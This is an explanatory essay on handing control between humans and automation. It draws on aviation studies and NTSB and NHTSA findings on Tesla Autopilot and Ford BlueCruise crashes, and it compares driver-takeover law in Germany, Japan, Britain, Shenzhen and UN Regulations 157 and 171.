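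When pilots had to abandon an approach, partial automation unexpectedly caused them to miss more of their assigned speeds. They missed 12 of 32 when flying by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, and two of 32 without the flight director. In discussing the arrivals, Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may have trouble with the automatic throttle when the autopilot is off. The Asiana pilot was also in that situation.

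The thinking skills needed for hand flying had held up much less well. The researchers tested the pilots without the computer that manages navigation and, separately, with faulty instruments and the automatic failure warnings disabled.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
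| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Keeping the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoiding a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

The last test used a fault similar to the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots recognised the airspeed problem, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half had at most two stall warnings before resolving the problem, and the other half had four to 13. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than those who had not.

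The researchers also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often tended to get more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). With so few pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. But good pilots may both have better mental skills and follow the automation more closely. The study didn't test the pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with pilots who had never used it, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

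Drivers are probably less likely to lose the physical skill of steering. Tesla owners in the MIT study still drove most of their miles by hand, far more manual practice than an Asiana pilot got. Their ability to anticipate what other drivers will do may be more vulnerable, though this experiment didn't test it. People who learn to drive in highly automated cars may also never master the basics. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand, and Casner and colleagues stress that hand-eye skills last only if people learned them well first.

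### What regulators changed

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA issued a safety alert, SAFO 13002, that encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. The NTSB investigator's slides list the alert along with new training for US airline pilots. That training, mandatory since 2019, includes flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall.

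The FAA followed this in 2022 with an advisory circular on flight path management, AC 120-123, which covers hand flying, automation use and monitoring together. Both the alert and the circular are guidance that airlines don't have to follow. Hand flying won't necessarily restore every skill in the table. Casner and colleagues thought that following a flight director by hand probably wasn't enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp, and that navigation and diagnosis needed separate practice.

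Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA expanded the procedure for a runaway tail adjustment and told crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches but still lost control. The NTSB then asked the FAA to test manufacturers' assumptions about pilots more rigorously and to require displays that show crews which action to take first. The written procedure was quicker to change, but it still depended on a crew carrying it out during an emergency.

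### How drivers differ from pilots

*The challenges of partially automated driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) uses research on cockpit automation to anticipate the problems drivers will have in partially automated cars. When the paper came out, Norman (2016) wrote that he had long considered the transition to full automation the most dangerous part. Pilots and drivers both supervise automation and rarely have to intervene, but their circumstances are very different.

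| | Airline pilots | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Usually seconds |
| Selection | Regular medical checks and selection by the airline | Nearly anyone who passes a driving test |
| Training | Repeated practice in simulators | Often none on the automation |
| Second crew member | Another pilot monitoring | Usually nobody |
| Nearby traffic | Kept well apart by controllers | Often in the next lane |
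| Procedures | Checklists and memorised actions | Mostly the owner's manual |
| Stopping | Impossible in the air | Often possible |

The difference in space between driving and flying is as important as the difference in time. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. If the automated steering switches off at 60 mph and the car drifts by one degree, it will cross the lane marking in about two seconds. An airliner that begins to descend at 1,000 feet a minute takes a minute to reach another aircraft 1,000 feet below.

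A second pilot is valuable but doesn't guarantee safety. Three people in the Asiana cockpit missed the mode change, and the two Air France co-pilots did not work out together that they were stalling. Casner's pilots had a colleague beside them whom the researchers had told not to point out problems. Drivers also have no one to point out problems, unless a passenger notices something.

Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, argue for minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars. Training could teach drivers which functions switch off separately and what to do when one does. Giving them the repeated practice that pilots get would be harder, particularly for a failure they may never meet.

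Procedures have limits too. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't fit. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related argument that designers across the discipline treat people's variability as a problem, although their usual solutions depend on it. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight used checklists, but they also had to work out that the tail was moving by itself. A driver has even less chance of finding a written answer in time.

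### Do aviation's lessons transfer?

These lessons probably apply to drivers too, because the main problems come from ordinary human attention and memory. Pilots are carefully selected and trained, yet they can still be startled, lose track of which mode the automation is in, or fail to notice that their speed is falling. Drivers with little training are unlikely to be immune. The drivers who learned to time Autopilot's reminders were similar to pilots who let their minds wander while the computer navigated.

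But drivers may not do worse than pilots in every takeover. Recovering a stalled airliner at night is much harder than steering around a parked car. A driver who doesn't understand what the automation is doing can often brake gently and keep steering while she works it out. Braking can be unsafe with a lorry close behind, but the Air France crew didn't have that option at all. Most drivers also practise steering every day.

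Airlines' good safety record shows that pilots can supervise automation very well, but they do it with regular training, a colleague, and controllers who keep other aircraft away. Drivers have none of these, so the record is weak evidence of how well they would cope. Mode confusion and surprise are more likely to carry over to drivers, because they don't depend on how airlines operate.

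## Can the car decide when automation may be used?

A car can easily keep its automation off on unsuitable roads, because a map and a satellite position show which road it is on. Fog and glare are much harder to handle, because the car has to detect that its sensors are working badly. Engineers have therefore also tried to help the driver decide, by checking that she is watching the road or showing her the system's confidence level. Some researchers would let software choose whether the driver or the automation controls the car.

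### Locking the automation out

A lockout stops the driver from engaging the automation outside its operational design domain. The NTSB backed the idea after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. It treated the design domains of Level 2 systems as a separate safety issue, and in 2017 it asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to build in safeguards that limit the automation to the conditions it was designed for.

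Almost three years after Williston, another Tesla hit another crossing lorry, at Delray Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver had engaged Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, at 69 mph. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died. Tesla's manual described Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but this road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. He could still switch it on because the software needed adequate lane markings but did not check the type of road.

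Tesla never officially answered the 2017 recommendation. But during the investigation of a third fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, it told the NTSB that design-domain limits do not apply at Level 2 "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

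Tesla was right that SAE leaves the decision to engage a Level 2 system to the driver. But as the NTSB (2021) objected in a letter to the Department of Transportation, SAE also treats the design domain of a Level 2 system as limited, and Tesla's own manual listed the limits. A driver can be responsible for choosing roads within those limits, and nothing in SAE's definitions stops a carmaker from blocking the system's use on other roads.

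The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers install these safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would use its powers over defects if problems emerged. The NTSB called this approach misguided, because it means waiting for crashes. By February 2021, the NTSB had rated the other five carmakers' responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable.

NHTSA's approach did eventually lead to a recall. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 reported Tesla crashes and set aside 489, for instance because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

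- 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften
- 145 cases of leaving the road when grip was poor, for instance in the wet
- 111 cases of leaving the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had weak controls on its use and drove in a way that encouraged drivers to trust it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* states that the update does not disable automatic steering. The update makes alerts more prominent and adds checks when a driver turns on automatic steering or uses it away from controlled-access roads. Tesla chose to supervise drivers more closely instead of locking them out, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was adequate.

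A lockout based on road type might have prevented many of the frontal collisions, but it would have done little about poor grip, because it would still allow automation on a wet motorway. To block automation there, the car would have to detect that the surface was slippery.

Ford locks out BlueCruise's hands-free mode on roads outside "Blue Zones", which are mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. General Motors' Super Cruise also depends on mapped roads. But Ford puts far fewer limits on the mode that requires hands on the wheel. The table describes the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E and is based on the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

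| | Hands-free mode | Hands-on mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Blue Zones only | Most roads with suitable lane markings |
| How the car checks the driver | Direction of gaze | Direction of gaze and force on the wheel |
| Maximum cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021), in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, argue that Level 2 systems must limit themselves to their design domains. They also warn that carmakers who adopt only some of their recommendations could make driver disengagement more dangerous. A partial lockout could plausibly do this, because if automation is unavailable on country lanes, the driver may assume that any road where it is available is suitable, including a motorway in fog.

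### What lockouts cost in handoffs

The driver has to take over whenever a lockout begins during a trip, and she may switch the automation back on when it ends. With the invented rates used earlier, leaving the automation on everywhere gives 1.95 crashes per million miles. Suppose a car uses the detector from the earlier example, which has a 90% detection rate and 5% false alarms, to lock the automation out for two miles at a time.

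If handoffs carried no risk, this lockout would cut the crash rate to about 1.28 per million miles. But it would also trigger 46,250 times per million miles, causing 92,500 handoffs. At one crash per 100,000 handoffs, these add 0.93 crashes, bringing the total to 2.20, which is worse than having no lockout. The lockout makes driving safer only if there is less than about one crash per 138,000 handoffs. Without the false alarms, the total at one crash per 100,000 handoffs would be 1.68.

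Lockouts by road type avoid most of these extra handoffs. The commuter leaves the motorway once per trip, and a system built for motorways would have to hand over at the exit anyway. Lane markings can fade and reappear every few hundred metres, so a strict minimum for their quality could switch the automation off repeatedly. A designer can reduce handoffs by allowing re-engagement only after the markings have been good for about a mile. In the example, each extra ordinary mile driven by hand matters very little compared with a handoff.

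Drivers can also fail to notice that the automation has switched off. While developing BlueCruise, Ford ran a trial with General Motors' Super Cruise. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80% of the participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed that the car could still steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. These figures suggest that a mid-trip lockout needs an unmistakable signal, though they don't describe BlueCruise as sold, because Ford changed its displays and alerts before launch.

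### Two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's limits on which roads allow hands-free driving did not prevent two fatal crashes eight days apart in 2024. On 24 February, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. Neither the Mach-Es nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. In each case, a vehicle ahead had swerved around the stopped cars moments before, and the NTSB found that both Mach-E drivers had adequate opportunity to see and avoid the hazard.

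Part of the explanation is that Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow down, above 65 mph, for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden needless braking in fast traffic. But hands-free mode was available up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver could take her hands off the wheel even though the cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle. Automatic emergency braking might still intervene, but Ford did not expect that generation of the technology to recognise a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

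The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit, so a careful reader could not have allowed for it. The car could easily have enforced the same limit on hands-free driving, since it always measures its own speed. That would also have left Ford with fewer false alarms to worry about, but drivers might have used the system less on roads with a 70 mph limit.

The Philadelphia crash happened in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. BlueCruise remained available there because the lanes were still wide enough. The car had a feature that reads speed limits and adjusts its cruising speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit, so even with the feature on, the car could have entered the roadworks at 65 mph. Under the same hard braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs about 74 metres to stop from 72 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. The NTSB concluded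 that at 45 mph the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

### Checking whether the driver is watching

BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. If she looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the system alerts her. The alerts become more insistent if she doesn't respond, and eventually the car brakes. But a 0.2-second glance ahead could restart the count.

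The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, his gaze alternated between the central screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He had received two alerts in the last 30 seconds, and the NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of those seconds.

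Under the five-second rule, a driver could in principle look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat, spending 96% of the time looking away without triggering an alert. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating body, uses a stricter test. The car must also detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the clock. The San Antonio driver's total was well over the ten-second threshold.

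The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. The car's last picture of her, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her facing forward and holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position with a phone, and the system classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera sits on top of the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not see the phone in front of it.

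Better cameras and stricter timers could fix both faults, but they can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road intends to act. The NTSB therefore prefers designs that give the driver something to do. It cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that let drivers steer along with the automation. These systems keep the car less precisely in the centre of its lane, and because drivers can feel this, they rely on the automation less. This only works if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and BlueCruise's hands-free mode lets them take their hands off.

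In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can do.
- NHTSA should require cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes. (Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.)
- NHTSA should require cars to record whether the automation was available and when it refused to engage, along with alerts and faults.
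- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone.
- Ford should make the same improvements to its own monitoring.
- Ford should keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and adapt its speed tolerances to the traffic and the road.

The NTSB had listed hands-free driving in roadworks with reduced speed limits among BlueCruise's deficiencies, but it did not ask Ford to lock the system out there. Adapting the speed rather than locking the system out would avoid two handoffs at each set of roadworks. The recommendation on recording may matter most for designing lockouts, because records of when the system refused to engage would show how often drivers try to use automation where it isn't suitable.

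Before the NTSB published its report, Ford had told regulators that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse, as Jacobs reports. Ford told The Wall Street Journal, for *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", and that owners had driven more than half a billion miles with it. The safeguards probably did work as designed in San Antonio, but the design counted a 0.2-second glance as attention. The mileage is weak evidence of safety without a complete crash count and a comparison with similar unassisted driving. Ford's safety claim also applies only to attentive drivers, so it doesn't show whether the monitoring does enough to keep drivers attentive.

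### Showing how sure the system is

A car could display the system's confidence level and let the driver decide whether to use the automation, instead of blocking it. This could help with conditions that vary by degree, such as fog, where any fixed limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested the idea in a driving simulator in 2013. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a longer time-to-collision than the others. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more.

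In the same year, Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers ride in a simulated automated car in snow, and gave one group a continuous display of how well the car could cope. That group took over faster on average when needed, but also trusted the system less and spent more time looking away from the road than the other group. The two experiments found opposite effects on trust, although both displays improved takeovers. Designers shouldn't aim to raise or lower trust in general, because a driver needs high trust on a clear motorway and low trust in fog.

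The extra time drivers spend looking away from the road would be a benefit at Level 3 but a serious side effect at Level 2. Drivers might start watching the display instead of the road, which is dangerous if the system makes an error while its confidence is high.

Kunze and colleagues (2019) tested a display that showed the automation's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. Drivers adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely, but the display also increased their workload. All three experiments took place in simulators, where the researchers controlled both the failures and the warnings. On a real road, the system has to estimate its own uncertainty. BlueCruise's monitoring rated the San Antonio driver as attentive with fairly high confidence, and a system whose camera is blinded by glare might rate the lane ahead as empty with just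 as much confidence, much as in the crashes behind NHTSA's visibility investigation.

Even an accurate probability is hard to act on. The driver in the earlier example had to be either 6% or 65% sure that conditions were degraded before switching automation off, depending on whether handoffs were risky. If a display reads "40% chance of degraded sensing", she has to work out which threshold applies while she drives, and the car is better placed to do that.

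### Handing over gradually

Takeovers might also be safer if the car kept helping with the steering for a few seconds. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, propose a rule that gives more help to a driver who is struggling. Her share of authority, α, runs from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where she does. During the transfer it is

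α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁e + k₂h, 1)

Here e is the car's distance from its intended path, h is the error in its heading, and k₁ and k₂ set how much each error counts. The shares determine how much weight the driver and the automation each give to staying on the path. A model then calculates how hard each would steer, given what the other is doing.

The researchers recorded ten people driving a simulator and used the data to build a mathematical model of each. They then used the models in place of human drivers to simulate takeovers at 120 km/h, with a lane change to avoid an obstacle and a five-second transfer of control. An abrupt handover produced the largest errors. In a harder manoeuvre with two lane changes, sharing control equally during the transfer reduced the total error by 10.64%, and the adaptive rule reduced it by a further 14.44%. For one modelled driver in the single lane change,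 the adaptive rule more than halved the range of steering input.

Oddly, the formula gives a driver who makes no errors an α of 0.5, so she never has more than half the authority during the transfer and receives the other half all at once when it ends. Five seconds is also short compared with the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in the Leeds simulator needed to steady their steering.

The method also assumes that the driver's intended path matches the automation's planned path, which is reasonable before a motorway exit. But if the driver swerves around a stopped car that the system has not detected, the rule would treat the swerve as an error and give the automation more authority to steer back towards the car. Gradual transfer is therefore best suited to planned handoffs, and the driver must always be able to override it immediately.

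### Letting software choose who drives

Balazadeh Meresht, De, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez developed an algorithm that learns when a machine or a human should have control. It treats a trip as a series of short steps. At each step, a switching policy chooses the driver, who then acts in their usual way. The algorithm adds up penalties for what happens on the road, for using each driver and for switching between them.

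Given all these quantities, the software can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the trip. Suppose the commuter has the automation on as she approaches one mile of fog, followed by half a mile of clear road, another mile of fog and 15 clear miles. The crash rates and handoff risk are the same as in the earlier example.

| Strategy | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| Leave the automation on throughout | 55.5 |
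| Switch off for each bank of fog separately | 63.5 |
| Switch off before the first fog and stay in manual | 49 |
| Switch off before the first fog and on after the second | 44 |

On the last 15 miles, switching the automation on is better than continuing by hand, even when the handoff is taken into account. One step earlier, in the second bank of fog, the driver should stay in whichever mode she is already using. Two steps before that, at the first bank, switching the automation off is worthwhile. Either bank alone would be too short to justify two handoffs, but together they justify a single period of manual control. A driver who considered each bank only as she reached it would not see the benefit of switching off.

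In practice, nobody knows the costs in advance. The algorithm starts with wide ranges of possible values for how each driver behaves and how the road changes. It plans as if the most favourable of these values were true, observes what happens, narrows the ranges and plans again. This gives a driver it knows little about a chance to do well. The algorithm's total extra cost, compared with the best possible policy, provably grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the extra cost per step shrinks towards zero. Cars in similar surroundings can also share what they learn about the road.

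The researchers tested this in a simulated obstacle-avoidance task. To learn by optimistic trial on a real road, the software would sometimes have to give control in fog to whichever driver, human or automated, had been tested less in fog. A real human driver is also less consistent than the one in the model. She steers worse just after a takeover, and if the car always chooses for her, she may stop paying attention to the conditions. The software also has to detect the fog ahead, so it would miss the same conditions that a lockout misses.

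### When there is no time to ask

The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki has argued that a machine should sometimes take authority without human approval. In one of his examples, an engine fails during take-off. Pilots who reject a take-off must do so before the aircraft reaches a certain speed, and if the engine fails just before then, they may not have time to decide and act. Inagaki showed mathematically that neither the pilot nor the machine should hold authority in every case, and that the machine should have it when time is very short.

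The same reasoning applies to takeovers on the road. In the invented response times used earlier, 80% of drivers respond within 3.1 seconds. Suppose every driver who responds in time avoids the crash, and an automatic manoeuvre avoids it in 80% of emergencies. The driver is then the better choice if more than 3.1 seconds remain before someone has to act, and the machine is better if less time remains. If there is time to wait, it is better still for the car to warn the driver first and brake at the last moment if she hasn't responded, as automatic emergency braking already does.

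But the machine has to detect emergencies correctly. In both BlueCruise crashes, the emergency braking could act without the driver but never detected a hazard. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could lower the nose without the pilots and did so repeatedly because of a faulty sensor. Giving a machine authority in an emergency is safest when a false intervention does little harm or a person can easily cancel it.

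Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan critiqued SAE's definition of Level 3 in 2019 and analysed ways to improve it. Level 3 depends on a proper response to every takeover request but does not guarantee that people can respond in time. The obvious remedy is to require the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as an automatic stop, when nobody responds.

In the earlier example, one response per million miles came too late. If a stop prevented nine out of ten of the resulting crashes, the added risk would fall to one crash per ten million miles. But the car would have to stop in the same conditions that had triggered its request for the driver's help, and a stop in a live lane can endanger others. If a BlueCruise driver ignores every alert, the car slows to about 6 mph when it can detect the lane lines and no vehicle is ahead, or stops completely when it can't detect the lines. If another Ford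 of the same type approached the stopped car from behind at 75 mph, its cruise control would not slow it down.

Level 4 removes the driver's fallback duty within the design domain. On the commute, a Level 4 car that could not handle fog would have to slow down and leave the carriageway before the fog became too thick. Once the car was parked, the commuter could take as long as she liked to look at the road and decide whether to drive. This would be less convenient for her, since a car with a cautious domain might stop on many winter mornings. The car would also have to recognise the fog without her help, because at Level 4 she might be asleep.

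## What does the law require of the driver?

The law treats a person using Level 2 automation as the driver, and she must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, some laws require her to take over only when the car prompts her, while others also require her to notice for herself when conditions no longer suit the automation, as may happen in fog.

Traffic law governs what people do on the road, and vehicle rules set what a car must be able to do before a carmaker may sell it. The vehicle rules largely determine how long the driver has to take over and what the car does if she doesn't respond.

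### Germany: "obvious circumstances"

Germany added sections 1a and 1b to its Road Traffic Act on 21 June 2017. According to the German parliament's research service, Level 3 driving had been unlawful or at least legally doubtful until shortly before then, because it lets the driver turn to other things.

Section 1b, as the legal publisher Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften* prints it, now lets her turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car. She must stay "wahrnehmungsbereit", meaning ready to perceive, so that she can meet her duty at any time. The duty is to take back control without delay in either of two cases:

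- the system asks her to
- she recognises, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold

The Act does not specify how many seconds the driver has to react. The German government's evaluation of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), explains that she must react without culpable hesitation, and that this depends on the individual case. She would presumably comply if she needed three seconds to put down a laptop, but not if she finished an email first. Whoever activates the system remains the driver under section 1a, even while the car steers itself.

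Section 1a also requires the car to be able to detect when a human needs to drive, and to alert her early enough for her to take over. The second case in section 1b makes the driver a backup for a car that has failed to detect this. If every car met the requirements perfectly, that case would hardly ever matter.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz lists this among the driver's duties to monitor the vehicle, which is hard to reconcile with her right to look away from it.

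These rules don't help a driver using a Level 2 system. The German federal government writes that driver assistance systems don't meet the technical conditions in section 1a, so looking away while using one can still count as negligence.

### Japan, Britain and Shenzhen

Japan opened its roads to Level 3 cars in April 2020. Article 71-4-2 of its Road Traffic Act forbids a driver to use the automation when its conditions of use are not met. It has no exception for conditions that are hard to recognise. The same article relaxes the ban on using a phone or watching a screen while the automation drives, but only for a driver who could immediately recognise that the conditions were no longer met and reliably take over.

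The conditions are specific to each car. For Honda's Level 3 Legend, which the transport ministry approved in 2020, they excluded heavy rain, dense fog or strong sun that left the system unable to recognise nearby vehicles or the road. That limit is sensible for an engineer to set, but a driver can't observe it, just as pilots couldn't observe the trigger in the American rule on large-droplet icing.

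Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the driver a much narrower duty. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The car can end this immunity by issuing a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request. It must then keep driving safely for a transition period long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control. When that period ends, she is responsible for the driving again, even if she has not taken control.

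The law commissions that designed the scheme recommended that a user-in-charge should have to stay receptive to a demand but should not have to watch the road for problems the car had missed. A British user-in-charge could therefore carry on reading in fog that the car fails to detect. Drivers can't rely on the immunity yet, because the Act is not fully in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

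Shenzhen, the Chinese city that passed its own rules for automated cars in 2022, took nearly the opposite approach. A driver using Level 3 or Level 4 automation there must stay in the driving seat, monitor the car and its surroundings, and take over immediately if the car issues a takeover request or is in a state unsuitable for automated driving. This makes the duty to supervise a Level 3 car close to the duty at Level 2.

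### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

Germany, Japan and Britain apply *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems, a kind of Level 3 automation for motorways. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself when it has to stop.

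A takeover request under the regulation starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop at once. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include a vibration or something else the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

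For a car travelling at 120 km/h, the shortest permitted sequence covers

33.3 × 10 + 33.3²/(2 × 4) ≈ 472 metres

and takes about 18 seconds. Before a planned handoff, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to complete this stop before it gets there. In the invented response times used earlier, just over 99.9% of drivers respond within ten seconds.

Bad weather and roadworks count as unplanned events, so the car must ask the driver to take over "upon detection". It must then normally wait ten seconds before it starts to stop, but fog may already have reached the car when it makes the request.

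This is less alarming because the car must keep driving during the request. It must adapt its speed to the weather and the range of its sensors, and always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. If a system reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², and fog cuts its range to 50 metres, the car can drive at no more than 72 km/h. A car that ignored stationary vehicles above a certain speed, as BlueCruise's cruise control did in the two fatal crashes, would not comply.

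A severe failure is an exception to the ten-second wait, because the car may then start to stop immediately.

The regulation also covers drivers who fall asleep or leave the seat. The car must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it must warn her and, within another 15 seconds, issue a takeover request. The regulation also guards against accidental switch-offs, which some of the interviewed Tesla owners had experienced. The off switch must resist accidental presses, and the car must make sure that the driver has control of the steering when she uses it. After she switches off, the car may not switch to another mode that still steers or controls the speed, so she is less likely to think that it is still driving.

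All these safeguards depend on the system detecting its own problems. The regulation requires the system to check itself constantly, including the range of its sensors, which is much more than a Level 2 system has to do. But approval tests can cover only some of the fog and glare that the car will encounter, so the system could still fail to issue a takeover request when one is needed.

### Must she notice the fog patch?

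Suppose the commuter is reading a novel in a Level 3 car in Germany, travelling at 120 km/h, and there is fog ahead on the motorway. The car gives no alert. Her duty to take over depends on whether "obvious circumstances" show her that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

A driver who notices fog may still not know whether the law requires her to take over. If the manufacturer designed the system to drive through fog at a lower speed, she has no duty to do so. If the system's description excludes "dense fog", she has to judge how dense the fog is. She could also reason that the car must detect when she needs to take over, so if it hasn't alerted her, it can handle the fog.

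She also has to see the fog. If it becomes visible from 200 metres away, she reaches it in six seconds. If she glances up briefly every 30 seconds, the chance that a glance falls within those six seconds is 6/30, or 20%. To be sure of seeing every such fog bank before she enters it, she would have to look up every six seconds. If section 1b required a Level 3 driver to look out for fog, she would have almost no more freedom than a Level 2 driver using BlueCruise, which alerts the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road.

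The duty therefore makes sense only if "obvious" means what a person would notice while doing something else. Smoke, a burst tyre or a car weaving across its lane would qualify. Fog might, if the light in the cabin turned grey or the car slowed suddenly. German traffic rules limit drivers to 50 km/h when fog reduces visibility below 50 metres, and an automated car has to obey them too. If it recognised such fog while travelling at 120 km/h, it would brake to 50, and most drivers who were reading would look up.

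But a car that detects the fog can also prompt her to take over if necessary. The second trigger exists for cases where the car fails to detect something. If it fails to detect the fog, it will hold its speed, so she will lose her strongest cue and have little reason to look up.

If the driver happens to look up from her novel and sees that the car is doing 120 in fog so thick that only two or three lane markings are visible ahead, she should take over. No system that obeys the traffic rules would drive that way, so the lack of a warning no longer suggests that the system is working properly. It is much less clear whether she should take over when visibility is 150 metres. Low sun is even harder to judge, because she can't tell from the sunlight on her page whether the camera is affected.

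This is only one reading of the Act. Appt, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, expected that courts would eventually have to define the obvious cases and reconcile them with the driver's freedom to look away. He thought this could create uncertainty for the first drivers to use the technology.

### What Regulation 171 asks of a Level 2 car

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), reprinted in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets rules for Level 2 systems and took effect on 22 September 2024. The rules are based on the assumption that responsibility never passes from the driver to the system, though they don't regulate drivers.

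A Level 3 system "shall recognise" every situation in which it has to hand back control, whereas a Level 2 system "shall aim to detect" its limits. The regulation uses "shall aim to" where a system may not always succeed. The manufacturer must list any limits that the Level 2 system can't detect and convince the approval authority that the system is safe despite them.

When the system detects that it has passed a limit, it must stop assisting in a controllable way and alert the driver immediately. If it detects a limit ahead, it must inform her with "appropriate lead time". It may not start outside limits that it has detected, so the rule in effect locks the system out beyond every limit the car can recognise. If glare blinds the camera and the software doesn't detect it, the rule doesn't make the system switch off, so the driver has to switch it off herself.

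The regulation therefore requires the car to check that the driver is watching. The table gives the latest times permitted at speeds above 10 km/h in the original 2024 version.

| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the car can confirm that she is watching |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 to 20 s |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 to 30 s |

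At 120 km/h, a driver who looks away for 18 seconds travels 600 metres before the car has to begin stopping. These times are upper limits, and a manufacturer may set shorter ones. They are also not a takeover period like the ten seconds at Level 3, because the driver is supposed to have been watching all along.

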